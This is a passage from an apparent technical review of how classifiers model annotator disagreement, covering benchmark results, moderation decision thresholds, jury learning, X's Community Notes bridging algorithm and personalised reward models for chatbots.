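4. A network computes the probability that a person with these attributes would answer "unsafe".

People with identical attributes always get the same prediction. The next table gives the correlation between the average prediction for a text and the actual share of "unsafe" labels. The two DICES sets contain chatbot conversations, and D3 contains social media posts.

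| Model | DICES-990 | DICES-350 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Separate output layer per annotator | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Fleisig's model, with demographics as text | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Parappan and Henao's model | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

The model did best on all three datasets, but the attributes may not be the reason. In DICES-350 every annotator labelled every conversation, so each average prediction covers the same people and can vary only with the text. A text-only model could in principle learn the same averages. The gain from 0.38 to 0.51 may therefore come largely from DeepSeek's descriptions, which the other models didn't have.

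Parappan and Henao also report nearly perfect calibration. For each text, they took the middle 90% of the predictions for different annotators and checked whether the actual share of "unsafe" labels fell inside that range. With perfect calibration, it would do so for 90% of texts. They repeated this for other ranges and fitted a line to the results, which should have a slope of 1. The slope was between 0.99 and 1.00 for their model and between 0.31 and 0.74 for Fleisig's model.

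This test treats differences between people as uncertainty about their average. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 66 people a 50% chance of saying "unsafe". Every range of predictions is then the single point 50%, but the actual share will usually be a little different, such as 47% or 53%, so a perfect model would fail the test on most texts. The training loss also includes a term that controls where the actual share falls among the individual predictions, which gives this model an advantage on the test. The correlations are better evidence that its forecasts are useful.

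### The 2023 comparison

Shahriar and Solorio (2023), in *SafeWebUH at SemEval-2023 Task 11*, compared training BERT to predict the soft label as a number with training a separate BERT for each annotator and averaging the predicted probabilities. They report that the per-annotator approach lowered cross-entropy by 0.21 on average.

| Dataset | Cross-entropy, direct | Cross-entropy, individual | Consensus F1, direct | Consensus F1, individual |
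|---|---|---|---|---|
| HS-Brexit (six annotators) | 0.309 | 0.169 | 0.887 | 0.881 |
| ArMIS (three annotators) | 0.575 | 0.268 | 0.759 | 0.721 |

The average covers only these two datasets (the gaps in the table average 0.22). The other two datasets in the competition had too many annotators, or annotators who were too inconsistent, for separate models.

In both datasets, the same people labelled every tweet, so the list of annotators gave no information about any particular tweet. The gain must come from something else. Averaging three or six separately trained networks tends to improve forecasts whatever they were trained on. The two methods also used different losses, so the equivalence above doesn't apply to them. A fairer control would average several soft-label models.

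The cross-entropies look too low. No forecast can score below the average entropy of the soft labels. In HS-Brexit, 13% of labels are "hateful" and Krippendorff's alpha is 0.35, which implies that two annotators disagree on about 15% of tweets. With six annotators, the average entropy is between 0.17 and 0.20, so a score of 0.169 would be essentially perfect. Another version, which also used the annotators' answers about whether the same tweet was offensive or aggressive, scored 0.083, which should be impossible unless the 168 test tweets were much less divided than the rest. The printed formula has only one term per tweet, so the calculation may have left out the penalty for "not hateful". The figure of 0.21 is therefore weak evidence for the individual route.

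Another team in the same competition found that predicting the level of disagreement can conflict with predicting each annotator's view during training. *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di* (2023) describes a model with a separate output for each annotator, trained on individual labels. The team stopped training when the cross-entropy with the soft labels was lowest, because the competition rewarded predicting the level of disagreement rather than individual views.

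### The 2025 competition

LeWiDi-2025 ("Learning with Disagreements") had four datasets. Its organisers, Leonardelli and colleagues, supplied annotators' IDs, ages and genders for all four, though with gaps, and more attributes for some datasets.

| Dataset | Items | Labels | Annotators | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm in replies (English) | 7,036 | 31,984 | 872 | 1 to 6 |
| Irony in replies (nine languages) | 18,778 | 94,342 | 506 | Yes or no |
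| Paraphrase (pairs of questions) | 500 | 2,000 | 4 | −5 to 5 |
| Textual entailment (VariErr) | 500 | 1,933 | 4 | One or more of three labels |

Task A was to predict each item's soft label and Task B to predict the individual labels. Fifteen teams took part, 11 of them in Task B. The organisers ranked teams on each dataset, treated statistically insignificant differences as ties, and averaged the ranks. Teams that skipped a dataset received the score random guessing would get on it.

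Besides Opt-ICL and DeMeVa, which show a language model examples of each annotator's labels, the tables below include these teams:

- twinhter trained BERT on pairs of a text and an annotator, with background information about the person.
- McMaster added demographic information to RoBERTa.
- BoN Appetit sampled several answers from a language model and combined them.
- PromotionGo trained a multilingual encoder on the soft labels for irony, with no information about annotators.
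- Uncertain (Mis)Takes entered only the soft-label task on entailment. It had a language model write 128 explanations per item and measured how much they conflicted.
- NLP-ResTeam added tokens for the annotator's ID, demographics and labelling habits.

The first table gives the distances for soft labels, with lower scores better. Distances are comparable only within a column.

| System | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | Entailment |
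|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.746 | 0.422 | 1.200 | 0.449 |
| DeMeVa | 0.792 | 0.469 | 1.120 | 0.382 |
| twinhter | 0.835 | 0.447 | 0.983 | 0.233 |
| McMaster | 0.803 | 0.439 | 1.605 | 0.638 |
| BoN Appetit | 0.928 | 0.466 | 1.797 | 0.356 |
| PromotionGo | – | 0.428 | – | – |
| Uncertain (Mis)Takes | – | – | – | 0.308 |
| NLP-ResTeam | 1.393 | 0.551 | 3.136 | 1.000 |
| Most frequent distribution | 1.170 | 0.518 | 3.231 | 0.595 |

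The second gives the errors on individual labels.

| System | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.156 | 0.289 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| DeMeVa | 0.172 | 0.300 | 0.134 | 0.228 |
| twinhter | 0.228 | 0.319 | 0.080 | 0.124 |
| McMaster | 0.213 | 0.311 | 0.199 | 0.343 |
| BoN Appetit | 0.231 | 0.414 | 0.228 | 0.272 |
| NLP-ResTeam | 0.291 | 0.326 | 0.418 | 0.345 |
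| Most frequent label | 0.239 | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.345 |

Opt-ICL, DeMeVa and twinhter took the first three places in both tasks, and all three built their soft labels from individual predictions. Leonardelli and colleagues conclude that understanding annotators' behaviour improves predictions overall. The irony results don't fit that conclusion well. Only Opt-ICL predicted individual irony labels significantly better than the most-frequent-label baseline, yet seven of nine submissions beat the baseline on the soft labels. (Two of the seven have identical scores.)

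PromotionGo tied with Opt-ICL for first place on irony soft labels. It enlarged its training data with rewordings and translations, trained to minimize the absolute distance used in the competition's scoring, and averaged several models. DeMeVa was second at predicting individual annotators but tied for sixth at predicting the spread. BoN Appetit tied with DeMeVa on the spread even though its error on individuals was far above the baseline's, so a system could predict the spread of irony labels well without predicting individuals well.

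The teams also tested which information about annotators helped. Opt-ICL depended on examples of a person's past labels and gained almost nothing from demographics.

The DisCo team found that simple ID tokens made the model's predictions more stable. NLP-ResTeam often got better results from vectors that summarise a person's labelling habits than from demographics, but the best choice depended on which score was used.

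Demographics, especially nationality and ethnicity, helped McMaster's smaller model. They added little on the sarcasm data, perhaps because it includes only age and gender, with some values missing.

The annotators of the paraphrase and entailment datasets explained their labels in writing. The top three systems on individual paraphrase labels all used these explanations. One of them, twinhter, came first on individual labels in both datasets and tied for first on the soft labels. If the systems also had the explanations for the test items, those explanations would nearly reveal the labels, so these scores may not carry over to texts without explanations.

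### Being told who labelled the test items

Systems in the competition could use the identities of the people who had labelled a test item to forecast their soft label. This helps if people differ consistently. Suppose half of a population would always give a tweet one label, the other half would always give it the other, and five people chosen at random label it. A text-only model's best forecast is 50%, which has an expected Manhattan distance of 0.375. A model that has the five people's identities and usual labels can reach a distance of 0. If each person is instead equally likely to give either label, both models have an expected distance of 0.375.

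Real datasets lie in between. If differences between people account for a fifth of the variance, as the repeated offensiveness labels suggest, knowing the five annotators removes at most a fifth of the sampling variance. For an evenly split item, this reduces the standard error from 0.22 to 0.20. Differences in encoders and losses could easily hide an advantage that small, which would fit PromotionGo's tie with Opt-ICL on irony.

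The same four people labelled every item in the paraphrase and entailment datasets, so their identities couldn't help a system distinguish one item from another. Knowing who the annotators are could help most on the sarcasm data, which have 872 annotators and four to six ratings per reply, and Opt-ICL and DeMeVa did lead there. But Ignatev and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict distributions directly, and Leonardelli and colleagues report that its results on sarcasm were comparable to those of the prompted language models.

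A researcher could measure the advantage of knowing who labelled each item by scoring one model twice on the same items, first averaging its predictions over the people who labelled each item, then over all known annotators, as DisCo does. The second score is the relevant one for a moderation team, because new posts have no labels and the team wants to know what its users will think.

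## Getting one decision from many predicted opinions

A moderator has to leave a post up or take it down, even when a model predicts that users are split. A developer can combine opinions before training, by reducing each item's labels to a consensus label and training the classifier to predict it. The developer can instead train the model to predict individual opinions, then combine those predictions by a stated rule.

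### The case for consensus labels

A classifier trained on consensus labels needs little compute because it runs the encoder only once per post. The developer doesn't need to know who gave which label, so they don't have to collect and protect annotators' IDs, race or politics. The classifier is also simple to test, because every item has one right answer.

A consensus classifier predicts the majority's answer about as well as models of individual annotators do, so a platform that wants that answer loses little accuracy by using one. A badly chosen individual model can even predict the average annotator's labels less accurately than a consensus classifier, as separate output layers did in tests by Mokhberian and colleagues.

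Consensus labels also make decisions easier to contest if the annotators applied a written policy. A user can argue that a removed post doesn't break the policy, and a human reviewer can check. If the decision depends on the predicted votes of people who never saw the post, the user has to argue that the model predicted those votes wrongly, and nobody can check that without asking those people. The advantage mostly disappears when annotators gave personal opinions, because the label then records only that, for example, three out of five people objected.

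Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, object that a majority vote also determines whose view counts, usually without anyone having chosen the voters. Developers often reuse datasets that others collected and don't know which groups the vote overrides. Xu and Jurgens add that non-experts may outnumber the real experts on complex tasks. Gordon and colleagues concede that a single consensus model can work well if the developer knows in advance whose views it should reflect and can afford to collect a large dataset from those people. But the developer would need new labels whenever the relevant people changed.

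### When 30% is enough

Suppose a model predicts that 30% of users would find a post offensive. The platform assigns 3 units of harm to leaving the post up for each user who finds it offensive, and 1 unit to removing it for each user who doesn't. Per 100 users, leaving it up does 30 × 3 = 90 units of harm and removing it does 70 × 1 = 70. Removing the post therefore does less harm, even though most users wouldn't find it offensive.

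If a share *p* of users finds the post offensive, removal is cheaper when

*p* × (cost of leaving it up) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of removing it).

If the two mistakes are weighted 3 and 1, the threshold is 25%. If they are weighted equally, it is 50%, so using majority rule means treating both mistakes as equally bad.

A consensus classifier is poorly suited to the 25% threshold because it estimates the probability that most people would call the post offensive. A good one will put this probability near zero both for a post that offends 30% of users and for one that offends nobody. A text-only model trained on soft labels instead estimates the share of users who would be offended, which can be compared directly with the threshold. Predicting the spread of opinion is therefore useful when one kind of error is worse than the other, but this doesn't by itself justify modeling individual people.

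The forecast has to be accurate near the threshold, and asking five people about the post is not enough. If 30% of the population objects, there is a 53% chance that at most one of the five will. The observed share is then 0 or 20%, and the post wrongly stays up. The post also stays up with a model tuned to minimise Manhattan distance from five-person soft labels, because the model's best forecast is 20%. Under squared error the best forecast would be 30%, so the choice of score can reverse the decision.

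### Whose 30%

Now suppose that a fifth of users belong to one community, and 90% of them find the post offensive, compared with 15% of everyone else. The overall share is still 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15% = 30%, so the soft label doesn't show the difference between the groups. The table shows the results of four ways of combining the two groups' opinions.

| Rule for combining | Share that counts | Decision at a 50% threshold | Decision at a 25% threshold |
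|---|---|---|---|
| Every user counts equally | 30% | Keep | Remove |
| The two groups count equally | 52.5% | Remove | Remove |
| Only the community counts | 90% | Remove | Remove |
| Both groups must pass the threshold | 15% (the lower share) | Keep | Keep |

The platform can't choose a row from the numbers alone. The post might be a slur against a religious minority that makes up a fifth of users, or satire about a politician whom a fifth of users support. The predicted opinions are identical in both cases, but many people would give that fifth extra weight only in the first.

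Counting everyone equally isn't neutral, because the result depends on who is counted. If the community makes up a fifth of users but only 5% of annotators, the average over annotators is 0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 15%, or about 19%. The post then stays up even at the 25% threshold, and whoever recruited the annotators determined that outcome, probably without knowing it.

### Jury learning

Gordon and colleagues want developers to make this choice openly. Their system predicts how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment, then lets the developer specify which kinds of annotators should decide and in what proportions. They built it for the large toxicity dataset discussed earlier, in which people rated comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic).

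The model combines three kinds of vector:

- A content vector comes from BERTweet, a text encoder trained on English tweets, and lets the model handle posts that nobody has rated.
- An annotator vector of 32 numbers captures how a person differs from the groups they belong to.
- Group vectors, for attributes such as race, gender and political affiliation, pool the ratings of all members.

The model joins these into one long vector *x*₀ and passes it through a Deep & Cross Network, a design from recommender systems. Its three "cross" layers multiply parts of the input with one another. In the software library that Gordon and colleagues used, each cross layer computes

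*x*′ = *x*₀ ∘ (*Wx* + *b*) + *x*,

where *x* is the previous layer's output and ∘ is the element-by-element product. The result contains products of text features and annotator features, so the model can learn that someone tolerates jokes about nationalities but not jokes about Covid. Three ordinary layers capture further interactions, and a final layer produces the rating.

Gordon and colleagues trained the whole model for two passes over the data, then froze the text encoder and trained the rest for eight more. They did this because text encoders overfit after a few passes, while new vectors need more training.

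To get a decision, the developer describes who should fill each of, say, twelve seats. A description can be as broad as "woman" or as narrow as "Black LGBTQ+ woman". For each post the system then takes four steps:

1. It predicts every annotator's rating of the post.
2. It fills each seat with a randomly chosen annotator who fits the description.
3. It averages the twelve predicted ratings. For yes-or-no labels, it takes a majority vote.
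4. It repeats the draw 100 times and returns the median of the 100 results.

The repetition matters because a single jury's verdict depends heavily on which jurors are drawn. Suppose six seats go to the community in the example above and six to everyone else, and jurors vote yes or no on removing the post. On average, 6.3 of the 12 would vote to remove it, but 41% of such juries would have a majority for removal, 23% a majority against, and 36% a tie. The system can show the developer this spread to indicate how fragile the verdict is. If the platform instead removed a post whenever more than a quarter of the jury voted for removal, over 99% of the same juries would remove it.

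The median also limits the effect of a few wrong predictions about jurors or a few unusual juries. It doesn't help when the model is wrong about most jurors in the same direction.

Gordon and colleagues describe two extensions. The first lets the allocation of seats depend on the post, for example giving half to women when the post is about harassment of women. The second searches for a "counterfactual jury", which reverses the verdict with the fewest changes in seats. In the example, a jury with two community members and ten others would average 3.3 votes for removal. Giving four more seats to community members would raise the average to 6.3, just over half of the twelve votes. This could show a user who wants to contest a decision how much it depended on the choice of jurors.

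### How well the juries work

Jury learning predicted individual ratings on unseen comments with an average error of 0.61, compared with 0.90 for a BERTweet classifier trained on aggregated labels. The improvement was largest for Black annotators, from 1.12 to 0.65, while for Asian annotators the error fell from 0.83 to 0.62. The BERTweet classifier was therefore much less accurate for some groups than for others, and jury learning nearly eliminated that difference.

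A version with group vectors but no annotator vectors had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from the annotator vectors. Orlikowski and colleagues point out that Gordon's team didn't test annotator vectors without group vectors, so it is unclear whether the group vectors improve the predictions at all. Even so, the developer still needs the group labels to fill the jury seats.

Gordon and colleagues also tested whole juries. For 550 comments, each rated by ten people, they compared the average of the ten predicted ratings with the actual average. The error was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the consensus classifier. They attribute the improvement to using the identities of the ten people who rated each comment. This is a fair test of a jury's predicted verdict, since a jury consists of specific annotators, but it doesn't show that the model better predicts what users in general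 think.

Eighteen moderators from Discord and Reddit took part in a study of what juries people would choose. Each saw sample comments and filled twelve seats by gender, race and political affiliation. Two juries were excluded because the moderators had used the "Other" category to mean "anyone", which left 16 to analyse. Thirteen moderators aimed for diversity or equal representation, and ten favoured groups that the sample comments targeted. White annotators had provided 74% of the labels in the dataset. The 16 juries had 2.9 times the dataset's share of non-white members and 31.5 times its share of non-binary members.

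On average, these juries reversed 13.6% of the consensus classifier's decisions, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points between moderators. Reversals were more common on contested comments. Pairs of annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time on comments where the verdict changed and 37.2% of the time on the others.

The comparison behind the 13.6% figure changes both the voters and the model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of choosing the jury. Some decisions would presumably have changed even with a jury that matched the dataset's make-up, and running that jury would have separated the two effects. A reversed decision isn't necessarily a better one, but the consensus classifier did poorly at predicting the ratings of the people the moderators chose, with an average error of 1.05 compared with 0.62 for jury learning.

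Gordon and colleagues acknowledge several risks. A developer who picks racist jurors gets a racist classifier. A platform could blame "the jury" for decisions that are its own responsibility. Filling seats by sexual orientation or religion requires sensitive data that someone might later recover. The researchers propose that platforms publish the composition of their juries and let outsiders experiment with alternatives, so that people can challenge the selection as lawyers challenge jurors in US courts.

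Publishing the rule about jury seats would partly answer the objection that predicted opinions are hard to contest, because a user could dispute that rule more easily than an unknown mix of annotators. But the jurors never see the post or discuss it, so the user still can't persuade them.

In practice, the method is also limited by how few annotators some groups have. The test data included only 54 Hispanic conservative men, for example, and Gordon and colleagues had to drop about 4% of the moderators' seat descriptions because too few annotators matched them.

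### Agreement across viewpoints in Community Notes

The social network X uses a different rule at large scale in its Community Notes programme. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X used to publish notes that a large enough share of raters found helpful. According to Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, users tended to approve notes by people who shared their politics and reject those by opponents, so a partisan majority could decide which notes appeared. In February 2022 X switched to a "bridging" algorithm, which favours notes that people with opposing viewpoints find helpful.

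The algorithm learns a vector for each rater and each note. With ratings coded as 1, 0.5 and 0, it predicts rater *u*'s rating of note *n* as

*μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ·*f*ₙ.

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains the terms. *μ* is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, and *i*ᵤ is how lenient the rater is. *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, each a single number in the core model. Their product is positive when the viewpoints match and negative when they clash. *i*ₙ is the helpfulness not explained by leniency or shared viewpoint, and X uses it to decide whether to publish the note.

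This model represents each rater with something like an annotator embedding, but it has no text encoder. A note's numbers come entirely from its ratings, so the algorithm can't evaluate a note that nobody has rated.

Suppose *μ* is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient (*i*ᵤ = 0), and each has a viewpoint of +1 or −1. The table compares two notes with 100 ratings each.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
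| Raters with viewpoint +1 | 90, all "helpful" | 80, of whom 60 "helpful" |
| Raters with viewpoint −1 | 10, none "helpful" | 20, of whom 15 "helpful" |
| Overall share "helpful" | 90% | 75% |
| Viewpoint of the note, *f*ₙ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unexplained helpfulness, *i*ₙ | 0.3 | 0.55 |

Note A's predictions must satisfy 0.2 + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ = 1 for one side and 0.2 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ = 0 for the other, so *i*ₙ = 0.3 and *f*ₙ = 0.5. Bertani and colleagues put the publication threshold at 84% "helpful" under the old rule and at an *i*ₙ of 0.40 under the new one. The old rule would have published only Note A, while the new one publishes only Note B.

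In this simplified version, the 90 raters can't outvote the 10, because *i*ₙ depends on the average of the two sides and not on their sizes. The real algorithm also penalises large values, and penalises *i*ₙ more than the viewpoints, so it attributes as much as possible to viewpoint. This would push Note A further below the threshold.

We can apply the same formula to the earlier post, with "offensive" in place of "helpful". If the community is at +1 and everyone else is at −1, the average of 90% and 15% is 52.5%, so *i*ₙ is 0.325 and the post stays up. If members of the community are spread evenly over both viewpoints, 30% on each side find the post offensive and *i*ₙ is only 0.10. Bridging therefore gives a minority more influence than a simple average does only when the minority lies on one side of the main division in the ratings.

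This is a less serious problem for Community Notes than it would be for removing hateful posts. Correcting a false claim can be useful even if the claim doesn't offend a particular group, and a note that both sides accept is probably more persuasive. But requiring both sides to agree that a slur is offensive would give people who don't mind it something close to a veto.

### The current rules and their effects

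*Auditing the Auditors* (2026) still gives 0.40 as the threshold for publication. According to Bertani and colleagues, a note needs at least five ratings before it can receive a status, and raters must have rated ten notes before their ratings count. X also waits at least 30 minutes before publishing any note that reaches the threshold. If a separate model predicts that the note's score will later fall below the threshold, X can wait up to 180 minutes more for further ratings, then use the formula to decide whether to publish the note.

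The delay addresses a real problem, since *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* found that 30.2% of displayed notes later lost their "helpful" status. In comments to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews moderation decisions at Meta, researchers reported that in November 2025, after criticism that notes appeared too slowly, X announced a pilot of a new way to combine ratings.

New raters are another problem. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) explains that the penalty on large values keeps a new rater's estimated viewpoint near zero until they have submitted enough ratings. AART uses the same partial pooling for annotators with few labels, but here it makes the algorithm treat new raters as politically neutral and credit their approval to the note rather than to a shared viewpoint. A group of partisans with new accounts could exploit this, although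 the ten-rating minimum makes that harder.

There is good evidence that the helpfulness term, *i*ₙ, works as intended within the model. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) tested a version with a single viewpoint dimension and found that *i*ₙ separated published from rejected notes, while a note's viewpoint alone did no better than chance (AUC 0.44).

Whether the switch improved the programme is less certain. Bertani and colleagues compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after it. Contributors split less cleanly into two opposing camps after the switch (a score for this fell from 0.74 to 0.65), but the share of negative interactions rose from 0.32 to 0.39. Ten independent evaluators judged 160 of the notes and scored the later ones higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Other things on the platform changed over the same months, so the algorithm may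 not have caused any of these differences.

The clearest drawback is that most notes never appear. Fortune (2025) reports a study of 1.76 million notes written between January 2021 and March 2025, of which X published fewer than 10%. Bertani and colleagues found that the bridging rule gave a status to fewer notes than the majority rule would have, and cite evidence that notes on polarising posts are the least likely to win broad agreement. Leaving a note unpublished is also a decision, and it favours whoever wrote the misleading post.

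Meta has adopted the same principle. According to its *Community Notes* page, a note appears only after people who have disagreed in past ratings agree that it is helpful.

Indicator counted eight AI contributors that wrote 50.3% of all visible Community Notes on X in the first three weeks of May 2026. In *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) emphasise that human raters still decide which notes appear, and regard raters' limited attention as the main constraint on the system.

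### Reward models

Developers of AI chatbots face the same problem when people disagree about which answers are good. They usually ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. The standard assumption is that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)),

where σ turns any number into a probability. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

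A single score per answer hides disagreement in the same way as a soft label. Suppose 60% of people like brief answers and 40% like detailed ones, and everyone picks their favourite kind nine times out of ten. Brief answers win 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of comparisons, so the reward model scores them 0.32 higher. It would learn the same difference if everyone were nearly indifferent and chose the brief answer 58% of the time. A chatbot strongly optimized for this reward gives brief answers to everyone. Indifferent people would hardly notice, but in the divided population 40% of users would keep getting the kind of answer they reject nine times out of ten.

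A reward model with a vector per person can tell these populations apart. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) and similar work compute the score as

*r*ₐ = *w*ₐ·*φ*,

where *φ* is a list of features of the answer, learned from everyone's comparisons, and *w*ₐ holds person *a*'s weights on them. In the divided population, the difference between a brief and a detailed answer would be +2.2 for one camp and −2.2 for the other. Among indifferent people it would be 0.32 for everyone.

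This helps more when people disagree more. When the training data contained a lot of disagreement, the reward-features model clearly outperformed both a model that ignores the person and models given the person's past choices in the prompt. Otherwise it only matched them. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) fitted a new user's weights from about ten answers, and people preferred the resulting replies to GPT-4o's standard ones 67% of the time, where 50% would mean no benefit. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one that asks users what they like might narrow the gap. In the experiment by He and colleagues, showing a language model examples of a person's choices, without fitting any weights, brought only small gains.

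A chatbot that uses personal rewards often doesn't need a single decision, because it can give brief answers to one user and detailed answers to another. Its developers still need a common rule for its default style, for answers that many people will read, and for requests it should refuse. Moderators do need a single decision, because they must keep or remove a post for everyone, except on platforms where users filter their own feeds.

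Combining personal rewards requires a way to compare the strength of different people's preferences, which voting does not. Suppose 60% of people choose brief answers 60% of the time, while the other 40% choose detailed answers 95% of the time. If each person gets one vote, brief answers win 60 to 40. If the developer averages the personal rewards, detailed answers win, because the difference in reward between the two kinds of answer is 0.4 for each person in the majority but 2.9 for each person in the minority. An ordinary reward model trained on the pooled comparisons would also favour detailed answers, because people choose them in 62% of those comparisons.

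Averaging is reasonable if people who choose consistently also care more. But the size of a person's reward reflects only how predictable their choices are. The minority may feel strongly about detail, or the majority may care just as much but have compared the answers in a hurry.
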